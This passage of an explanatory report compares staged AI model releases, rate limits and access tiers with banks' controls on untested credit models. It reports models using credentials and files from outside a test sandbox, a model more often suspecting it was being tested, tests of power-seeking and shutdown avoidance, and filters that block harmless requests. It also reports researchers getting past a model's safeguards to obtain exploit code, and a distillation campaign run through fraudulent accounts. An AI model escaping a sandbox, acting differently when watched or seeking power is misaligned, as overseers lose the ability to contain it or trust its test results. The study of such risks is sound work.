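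**Adversarial users.** Suppose one request in a billion, worded in a particular way, gets the model to give dangerous help. Ordinary users would almost never send it, and the developer could record 300 million requests without seeing it. An attacker who finds that wording can use it every time and share it with others. The failure rate for attackers who use it is then close to 100%, whatever the rate for ordinary users.

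**Dependent failures.** Suppose 50 businesses send the 100,000 daily requests, each through its own application. If the model fails in one application, it may fail in all 2,000 of that business's daily requests. The developer then has closer to 50 independent trials than 100,000. If no failures are observed, the upper bound on the share of applications where the model fails is about 6%. Another 30 days with the same 50 businesses would barely lower that bound. If the full release serves 50,000 businesses, the model could fail at up to about 3,000 of them within that bound.

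Loans can also fail together, for example in a recession. A cap still limits the total loss, but the number of loans that performed well is a poor guide to how far the bank can raise the cap.

When even one failure would be unacceptable, the evidence for releasing a model has to come from tests designed to provoke the failure, or from safeguards that work even if the model fails. Bounding the failures in the next N requests at one takes about 3N requests without a failure. At 100 million requests a day, bounding catastrophic failures at one a year would take about 110 billion such requests, or three years at full scale. The developer would have to run the risk for three years to show that it was that low, and one catastrophe a year would still be unacceptable.

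### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three counts only failures, so it treats a model that nearly failed many times the same as one that never came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the near misses. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that the model refuses 999 times may succeed on the thousandth. For each test query, the researchers measured the probability that it would produce the harmful behaviour, which they called its elicitation probability. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries in the test set to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

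The extrapolation relies on a pattern the researchers found in the tail of the distribution. When they converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), the score of the riskiest query tended to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could therefore forecast harmful answers at launch even if it saw none in its tests.

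In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong.

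The direction of the error matters more to an approver than its size, because an underestimate could lead them to approve a release that should wait. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword from the harmful instructions. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

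The researchers also tested for behaviour that no user had asked for, such as a model choosing to gain power or avoid being switched off. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The forecast for the worst set was wrong by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points where the model had not favoured the harmful option in any evaluation case, which is when an approver most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

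Jones and colleagues tested forecasts that extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Going from 30,000 tests to a month at 100 million requests a day is a factor of 100,000. The steps in the rollout example fit this range better, because the second stage handles only 100 times as many requests as the first. The researchers suggest using a small beta test to collect representative queries, and updating the forecast during deployment to estimate how long use can safely continue. They did not test the forecasts against attackers who adapt to the model or changes in the kinds of queries users send.

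A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), found that the forecast can be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, all eleven language models tested had a higher probability of beginning a response with an offensive word than the forecast predicted. The researchers propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two small test systems. It also helped in language models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A developer would have to apply the training before release, so it cannot improve a forecast for a finished model.

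It is also difficult to measure the probabilities with few samples. If 500 ordinary samples for a query contain no harmful answer, the upper bound on the probability of one is 3/500, or 0.6%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with the same number of samples. The method alters the model's internal activity to create a version that produces harmful answers more often, then corrects mathematically for the difference between the two versions. This gives a better estimate for a query the developer already has, but does not predict which queries users will send.

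On this evidence, a bad forecast is a good reason to hold a rollout at its current stage, but a reassuring one is a much weaker reason to speed the rollout up. The largest known errors in reassuring forecasts come from inputs that nobody thought to test.

### Rate limits and the number of accounts

A rate limit caps how many requests one account can make in a given time. It limits total use only if the number of accounts is also limited. If 100 approved customers can each send 1,000 requests a day, the total cannot exceed 100,000. If anyone can open an account and 50,000 people do, the same rate limit allows 50 million.

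Rate limits can slow an attacker who needs many attempts. Suppose a disguised request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An account limited to 100 requests a day would need 100 days on average to succeed, but an attacker with 100 accounts would need only one. Jones and colleagues found in experiments that repeated attempts could make a harmful answer very likely even when no single query produced one reliably.

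Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows that large numbers of accounts are a practical problem. It reports that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic said their purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and the three companies are its competitors.

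The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each over the whole operation. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would not have stopped an account with that average, and a much lower limit would have restricted ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, services that resell access spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced those it banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with unrelated customer requests.

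A cap on total use would have been a greater obstacle. Under a cap of 100,000 requests a day, 16 million exchanges would have taken 160 days even if the fraudulent accounts had used the entire allowance. Large-scale extraction depends on volume, so a total cap can slow it enough to make it less useful. The cap would do little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

Determined misusers may arrive in the early stages of a rollout, before the developer knows the model well. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

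For a rate limit to work, the developer has to apply it to groups of accounts that act together. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing in one of the campaigns, and says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity. It has also strengthened verification for the types of account that fraudsters exploited most. A developer that finds 500 linked accounts could give them one shared allowance, which would be harder to evade than separate limits.

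The European Commission's trading rules address a similar problem at firms that let clients send orders to a market through the firm's own connection. The firm must give each client a unique identification code and apply its limits to each one. Only the firm may change those limits. If a client resells the access, the firm must still be able to tell the different streams of orders apart, though it does not have to know who is behind them. An AI developer that sells through resellers could require separate identifiers in the same way, so that one large account does not hide thousands of users.

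### How effective each limit is

The ratings below are judgements based on the worked examples and the evidence above. They assume the developer or bank can enforce the limit.

| Measure | Against accidents | Against deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total use | High: reduces the number of failures roughly in line with volume | Moderate if the misuse needs many requests, low if it needs only a few |
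| Staged rollout | High if failures show quickly and reviewers recognise them, low if failures are delayed | Low: attackers may arrive early or wait for a later stage |
| Rate limit per account | Moderate: contains a faulty application or runaway agent, but not a fault that affects everyone | Low if accounts are easy to create, moderate if the developer verifies and links them |

If one answer from the model is enough for misuse, the approver should assume that someone will get it despite the limits on use, and should check whether other safeguards would stop the harm.

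The total cap and the rate limit work best together. With a cap of 100,000 requests a day and no rate limit, one customer's faulty program could use up the cap by morning and shut out everyone else, putting pressure on the developer to raise it. A rate limit of 1,000 requests a day per customer would hold that customer to 1% of the total. Fraudulent accounts could still crowd out real customers, so the developer should check who is using the model before it treats reaching the cap as a reason to expand use.

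## Limiting who uses the model and for what

A usage cap limits how much a bank relies on an untested model, but it applies to every loan alike. Because banks usually have better evidence about some borrowers than others, a bank can also limit the model to certain products or borrowers, called a restricted portfolio. This mainly lowers the chance of failure in the formula for expected harm.

### How a bank draws the boundary

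While validation continues, a bank can use a new scorecard only for the types of borrower well represented in the data used to build it, and send everyone else to its older model or to a credit officer. Suppose the data cover 40,000 salaried borrowers and 300 self-employed ones, and 5% of each group defaulted. The 95% range for the true default rate is about 4.8% to 5.2% for the salaried group, but about 3% to 8% for the self-employed group, which had only 15 defaults. Fifteen defaults are also too few to test whether the scorecard ranks self-employed applicants in the right order.

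The bank should limit the new scorecard's use based on facts the loan system can check before the scorecard runs, such as the product, loan size or source of income. If the bank instead lends only to people the scorecard rates as low risk, the limit depends on the scorecard's accuracy, which nobody has tested.

Someone also has to verify those facts. A broker who notices that the bank approves salaried applicants faster may describe a self-employed plumber as an employee of his own company. The bank would discover this from tax records but not from a ticked box on the application form.

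Rare combinations of characteristics are easy to miss. The bank's data may include thousands of borrowers under 25 and thousands of loans above £20,000, but hardly any loans above £20,000 to people under 25. A boundary that checks age and loan size separately would let the scorecard decide applications from this group despite the lack of data.

Restricting which borrowers a model is used for does not protect a bank against faults that affect the permitted borrowers too. Suppose a bank uses a scorecard only for salaried applicants. If a coding error causes monthly income to be treated as annual income, their scores will be as wrong as anyone else's. The bank therefore still needs to cap its lending to the permitted borrowers.

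### The outcomes a bank never sees

Even a bank with plenty of data knows loan outcomes only for the applicants it accepted. Estimating how rejected applicants would have performed is called reject inference, a long-standing problem in credit scoring.

Suppose 1,000 people with short credit histories apply for loans. Credit officers accept 200, mostly people whose employers vouched for them, but the bank doesn't record the references. Eight of the 200 (4%) default. A scorecard built from these records will predict a 4% default rate for all applicants with short credit histories. If the bank then uses the scorecard to accept all 1,000, and 12% of the other 800 default, it will have 104 defaults, a rate of 10.4%.

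Ordinary validation would probably not catch the error. Validators often test a scorecard on loans that its developers set aside, but those loans also went to people the officers had picked. About 4% of these loans default as well, so the scorecard looks accurate.

The accepted borrowers are a fair guide to the rejected ones only if, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision to accept had nothing to do with the risk of default. In symbols:

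P(default | recorded facts, accepted) = P(default | recorded facts)

This holds if the officers used only facts that the scorecard also uses. It fails in the example because they relied on references that the scorecard does not include. If the bank has never accepted anyone with a particular set of facts, it has no outcomes to compare.

Analysts can assume that rejected applicants default at, for example, twice the rate of accepted borrowers with similar scores, but the bank cannot check this multiple against its own data. The bank can also get actual outcomes by asking a credit bureau how the people it rejected repaid other lenders, though these are missing for anyone every lender turned down.

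The most direct evidence comes from lending to a random sample of people the bank would normally reject. In the example, the bank could lend £1,000 each to 200 of the 800. It should expect 24 defaults, which would cost £14,400 if it loses 60% of each defaulted loan. If the scorecard's 4% forecast were right for this group, the chance of 24 or more defaults would be below one in 100,000, so the test would almost certainly expose the error. The loans should be small because some borrowers will struggle to repay them. If the officers choose the most promising people instead of sampling at random, the original bias will return.

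### Early AI users are a selected group too

An AI developer can use access tiers to restrict a model by customer, task, or both. Each tier permits certain capabilities, depending on who the user is and which checks they have passed. Like a bank, the developer then learns only about the people it admits.

Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for access and ten of them have malicious aims. Checks that catch nine of the ten, and wrongly turn away a fifth of the 990 honest applicants, would admit 792 honest organisations and one attacker. If the developer first gives access to 200 of these, chosen at random, there is about a 75% chance that the attacker is not included. A month without misuse is then the most likely result whether or not the model's safeguards work. Better vetting therefore makes a clean record weaker evidence of what would happen after a public release.

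Selected users provide better evidence about some things than others. A security team at a large company can report how often the model breaks code or refuses legitimate work, and is more likely than an ordinary user to notice strange behaviour. But its experience is weak evidence of how the model answers a teenager who asks for medical advice.

A bank might admit a random sample of rejected applicants, but doing the same with an AI model would be reckless if the model could help an attacker do serious damage. The closest substitute is to have skilled testers attack the model under supervision. They need enough time and freedom to try what a determined criminal would try, because a brief, mild test by outsiders, like a record of use by vetted customers, is weak evidence of how the model would respond to deliberate misuse.

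### Claude Mythos Preview

AI developers restricted several of their most capable models in 2026, but mostly for reasons other than unfinished validation. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

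Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model for defensive work on important software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a known danger, and more testing would not have made the model safe to release. Anthropic had no plans to release it generally, and wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs before it released any model of similar ability at scale. Those safeguards were unfinished. Anthropic planned to try them first on a less dangerous model, which limits the harm if they fail, but success there does not prove that they will work on a stronger model.

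Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet built the robust safeguards needed for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

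### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that blocked high-risk requests and many harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the system passed some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A bank does much the same when it restricts a new model to one portfolio and uses its old scorecard for other applicants. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

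A restriction on users, like a bank's boundary, works only if someone can check the fact it depends on. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

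Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

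Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it had some outside support. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. The government's concern is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the letter imposing the order gave no specific details.

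On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 to return for use by what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). News reports relayed by Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number at around 100 organisations. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned before the version with more, which suggests that the government gave great weight to who the users were.

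The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day with a new filter that, by Anthropic's measurements, stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to restore access for its other partners. The suspension was a response to a reported weakness in the safeguards, not to unfinished validation.

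### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 partners

On the day the government cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government asked for a limited start and that OpenAI told it who was taking part. However, ABC News and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that the government had approved the partners. OpenAI's announcement calls the partners trusted but doesn't name them or give any other criteria for choosing them.

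The restriction began with a government request, but OpenAI also gave the limits of its testing as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety framework. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI cautioned that such tests cannot cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

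OpenAI had already used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to run automated searches for ways around the safeguards. Human testers from outside the company had also attacked the safeguards and were to continue during the preview. OpenAI warned that its filters might block or delay legitimate requests during that period.

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. Twenty trusted partners could provide fairly good evidence about normal work. But because they were already trusted, like the borrowers whose employers had vouched for them, the evidence about misuse had to come from the testers. OpenAI expected to make the model generally available within weeks.

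### The autumn releases

OpenAI gave its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, a Critical rating, which it announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, it began giving access to a limited set of organisations. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), promised access for paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. A few days of limited access can reveal little beyond crashes and obvious faults.

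The longer-lasting restriction on Astra limited what people could do with it. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to reserve the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI imposed this restriction in response to a dangerous ability it had already found.

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. On 30 September, it released the model only to a restricted group, withholding it from the public for the time being. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives the reason in its headline, but an approver would need to know whether "safety concerns" means that tests had revealed a danger or that they were incomplete.

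In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised research into vulnerabilities. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the first users were selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). These customers included security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco.

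OpenAI added monitoring specific to cyber work, limits on requests that could severely harm essential services, and checks on whether the model's behaviour matched the customer's authorisation. By default, API requests had to come from networks OpenAI had approved.

The main reason was again a known danger, since OpenAI rated the model Critical. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. Outsiders have done little to verify these figures.

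OpenAI first gave access to some of the Daybreak Red customers it had already vetted and approved, and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. A staged rollout like this can compensate for missing evidence if the developer uses the delay to find out something specific.

The table separates the grounds for each restriction. "Later access" includes plans that the developer announced at the time.

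| Release | First users | Main ground | Later access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations | Known danger | About 150 more organisations in June |
| Mythos 5, after its suspension in June | Around 100 US organisations | Government order | Verified security teams could apply for its successors from October |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | About 20 partners | Government request, with some missing evidence | General release planned within weeks |
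| GPT-6 Astra, September | A limited set of organisations | Known danger, for its cyber abilities | Paying users planned within days, without advanced cyber help |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | A restricted group | Unspecified safety concerns | Withheld from the public for the time being |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Known danger | All approved Daybreak Red customers planned within weeks |

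Only the Sol preview clearly used restricted access to compensate for unfinished testing, and even in that case the government's request came first. These releases show that developers can restrict customer access, but they provide much less evidence of how well such restrictions make up for missing tests.

### How access tiers work

On 6 October, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and announced that Glasswing members would move to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions. All tiers include Mythos models, but the safeguards vary by tier.

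| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Main checks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity or business registration, description of security work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Evidence of professional standing, staff background checks | Up to 75 |
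| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Up to 25 |

Each higher tier allows more dangerous work and requires stronger proof, and the upper tiers also limit how many people in an organisation may do that work. This resembles lending authority in a bank, where a junior officer may approve a small standard loan but a large or unusual one goes to a senior committee.

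An AI developer could use the same structure when tests are missing. If nobody has finished testing how a model behaves when it attacks industrial control systems, the developer can block that work in every tier, or allow it only for a few customers who test on isolated equipment, and still permit ordinary code review. The restriction would then match the gap in validation, as the bank's limit to salaried borrowers does.

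The checks vary in strength. Anthropic asks for evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. But it asks organisations to attest to their own security controls, including background checks and restrictions on outgoing network traffic, and an organisation may overestimate how good its controls are.

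Rejected applicants may apply again after seven days. If each review independently caught nine in ten malicious applicants, an attacker who applied five times would have a 41% chance of getting in. Reviewers can avoid this by linking each application to the earlier ones and asking what has changed.

Anthropic also limits what approved customers may pass on to others. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and the organisation must apply separately to serve clients. A security firm can use the model for a client if its own staff review the results and the client never sees the raw output. In the version of the rules that includes Mythos 5.2, Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model.

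A provider can serve many more people by giving them only a model's finished results than by vetting them one by one for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can steer the model. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Users receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes but cannot ask the model to write an attack.

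This control is stronger than a promise by the customer, because the product leaves out the features needed for misuse. Its protection still depends on what code the user submits. Anthropic says the scans cover code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code, and a list of unfixed flaws in widely used software would be valuable to an attacker. The developer would need to check who owns the code, or send findings about other people's code to the people who maintain it.

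### What vetting cannot stop

Vetting works best against customers who intend to misuse a model. In the example of 1,000 applicants, it rejects nine of the ten attackers but also 198 honest organisations. Stricter checks might catch the tenth attacker, but they would reject more honest applicants, and other ways to misuse the model would remain.

Attackers can also get access by stealing an account. If the 793 admitted organisations have 25 users each, there are about 20,000 accounts. If thieves took over one in 5,000 of them in a year, there would be about four stolen accounts, compared with one attacker who got through the vetting. The developer would then gain more from better account security than from stricter reviews.

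Several conditions in Anthropic's programme address this risk. The programme requires multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, and higher tiers require a type that resists fake login pages. If an organisation exceeds its tier's user limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Organisations must also replace API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would then work for three and a half days on average, whereas one without an expiry date would work until somebody noticed the theft. From 15 December 2026, the lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys. Like rate limits, replacing keys does little to stop an attacker who needs only one answer.

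Unauthorised people can gain or keep access through a partner without stealing it. An employee may share a login, a contractor may keep access after a project ends, or a firm may build the model into a service that outsiders can reach. The approver should count everyone who could use a partner's access, because a preview for 20 organisations may reach thousands of people.

Vetting also does not stop harmful behaviour by the model itself. Anthropic tested for this with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

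The scenarios tempted the models to escape, so 39% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would overstep in normal work. But it shows that the model had this tendency while Anthropic was limiting access to trusted defenders, whose good intentions would not have removed it. The lower figure for Mythos 5.2 also needs care, because that model said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

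OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber raise the same issue. Without the safety instructions it uses in deployment, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. At those rates, 10,000 such runs would produce about 7 incidents with the new model and 551 with the old one, however carefully OpenAI had chosen the customers. As with the Hugging Face breach, limiting what the model can reach would help more than vetting customers.

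Vetting customers is moderately to highly effective against deliberate misuse by them. It does little against stolen or shared accounts unless the developer also secures those accounts, and almost nothing against faults in the model. Restricting the permitted tasks works better against faults, but only if the tests cover those tasks and the system can block others.

### The dispute over who gets access

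OpenAI agreed to the government's request for a limited Sol preview but objected to making the process permanent. It argued that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. A developer can do harm by turning customers away, as a bank can by rejecting sound borrowers, and that harm will not appear in the developer's incident record.

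The objection has some merit. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one in 1,000 of them. A small hospital with badly maintained software may need help more than a technology company with hundreds of security engineers, but it is less likely to be selected as a partner.

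Gating is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. When the maintainer of a browser or operating system fixes one, the update protects everyone who installs it, including people without access to the model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as a way to reduce the risks of broad access and urges policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk.

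Wider access might also have helped less than its supporters suggest, at least at first. Anthropic found that the main bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming, reporting and repairing them. Thousands of new users could have sent volunteer maintainers more reports than they could handle. But the model can also write repairs, and an organisation with its own private software cannot rely on a Glasswing partner to fix it.

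Restricting access to a model gives defenders an advantage while the model is far ahead of its rivals, but mostly handicaps them if attackers can use another model that is nearly as good. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, which makes restricting access a temporary measure. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique are right, the suspension of Fable 5 took a tool away from defenders without denying attackers the ability in question.

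The companies do not object in principle to restricting who can use their models. OpenAI chose to limit GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, and Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier with the government. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It believes the June order met none of these conditions. The Sol preview took place under an executive order whose vetting framework was still incomplete.

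When developers choose who gets access, they help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Axios described this as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. A developer may favour large customers or business partners, and a government may favour companies it is on good terms with. ABC News reported that Anthropic's chief executive had a more contentious relationship with the administration than others in the industry. That does not show that politics influenced the June decisions, but outsiders cannot rule it out without published criteria.

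An approver can reduce this problem by writing the admission criteria before choosing the customers and recording a reason for each refusal. An auditor who has these records, rather than only a list of 20 approved names, could then test a sample of decisions against the criteria, as bank auditors do with rejected loan applications.

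## Adding a margin for error to the model's output

Besides limiting the volume, customers and tasks a model handles, a bank can adjust the model's output with an overlay, a correction made outside the model to allow for its weaknesses. If a new scorecard predicts that 4% of borrowers will default and the bank suspects this is too low, it can plan for 6%.

The effect depends on how the bank uses the higher figure. If it uses the 6% only to decide how much money to set aside, it makes the same loans and has the same defaults, but has more money to cover them. If it also uses the 6% to decide which applications to accept, it will turn some applicants away and avoid some of the losses.

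### Building an overlay

The bank that lends $20 million a month through an untested scorecard and loses 60% of every defaulted loan should start by naming the weakness it wants to allow for. For example, the developers may have built the scorecard from loans made when interest rates were low, and rates have since risen. A vaguer reason, such as "model uncertainty", would give nobody a way to judge how large the overlay should be or when the bank can drop it.

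Next, the bank estimates the size of the error. It may find that defaults in an older portfolio were 50% higher in years of high interest rates. The older borrowers may differ from the new ones, but a reviewer can check the figures. The bank then moves the output in the safer direction, from 4% to 6%, which raises the money it sets aside on each month's lending from $0.48 million to $0.72 million. If the true default rate is 8%, the bank will lose $0.96 million, and the overlay will cover only half of the shortfall. The bank can't know the true rate in advance, so it still needs its cap on lending.

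Reports should show the forecast both with and without the overlay. Suppose the scorecard forecasts that 4% of borrowers will default, the overlay raises the forecast to 6%, and 6% default. Someone who sees only the adjusted forecast will conclude that the scorecard is accurate, although its own forecast was a third too low.

Before it sees any results, the bank should also set a rule for removing the overlay. For example, it might remove the overlay if the first 1,000 loans produce fewer than 50 defaults in a year. This will happen more than nine times in ten if the scorecard's 4% is right, but less than one time in ten if the true rate is 6%.

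### The UK requirements

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority covers overlays, which it calls post-model adjustments, in Principle 5.1 of its model risk statement. A bank should record why it made an adjustment, how it calculates the amount and when it will reduce or remove the adjustment. Decision-makers should see the results with and without the adjustment, and someone with enough authority should approve adjustments to important models.

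An independent reviewer should check whether the adjustment is still relevant, whether its reasoning and data are sound, and whether the result is plausible. The reviewer should also look for the root cause, because a serious fault in the model may need repair. A bank should decide in advance how long an adjustment can last before it triggers new validation or repairs. If the same weakness needs repeated adjustments, the bank should consider whether the model's design is wrong.

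Some consultation respondents feared that heavy requirements would discourage banks from using adjustments. According to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), the regulator changed Principle 5.1 to recognise the need for proportionality. The final text ties the depth of the independent review to the size of the adjustment.

Adjustments can also compound when one model's output feeds another, so the regulator expects banks to assess the effect on the second model. Suppose one team raises a default estimate by 50%, and a second team, unaware of this, adds 50% to the losses it calculates from that estimate. The final loss figure will be 2.25 times the unadjusted figure, although each team intended to add only 50%.

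### The European margin of conservatism

European Union law requires a similar margin from banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for the EU's bank supervisors, explained how to build this "margin of conservatism" in its 2017 guidelines. The bank first gets its best estimate by correcting any error whose direction it knows, then adds a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

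The margin has three parts. The first covers faults in the data or method, the second covers changes such as looser lending standards, and the third covers the statistical error from a limited number of borrowers.

Suppose a bank has records of 300 self-employed borrowers, of whom 15 (5%) defaulted, but it learns that a closed branch failed to report some defaults. It corrects its estimate of the default rate to 5.5%. It adds 0.3 percentage points because the correction is itself uncertain, and 0.5 points because it has recently relaxed its lending rules. To be about 90% confident that the sample has not led it to underestimate the rate, it adds another 1.7 points, which brings the final estimate to 8%.

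Recovering the branch's records would remove the 0.3 points from the margin, and data on 3,000 borrowers instead of 300 would cut the 1.7 points to about 0.5. Under the guidelines, banks should plan such improvements and not treat the margin as a substitute for them.

Someone deciding whether to approve a model for use before validation is complete can apply the distinction between a known error and uncertainty. When important tests are missing, the bank often doesn't know which way the model is wrong, so most of the overlay will be a margin for uncertainty. The approver should therefore be suspicious of an overlay figure that looks precise.

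### A margin that grows with the evidence

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, ties one margin for models of trading losses to the model's past accuracy. Each day, the model estimates value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should have an average of 2.5 breaches, or days when the loss exceeds the estimate.

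Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement was normally its average ten-day value at risk over the previous 60 days, multiplied by at least 3. The multiplier rose with the number of breaches. The current Basel standard still counts breaches of value at risk but starts from a multiplier of 1.5.

| Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, current standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
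| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

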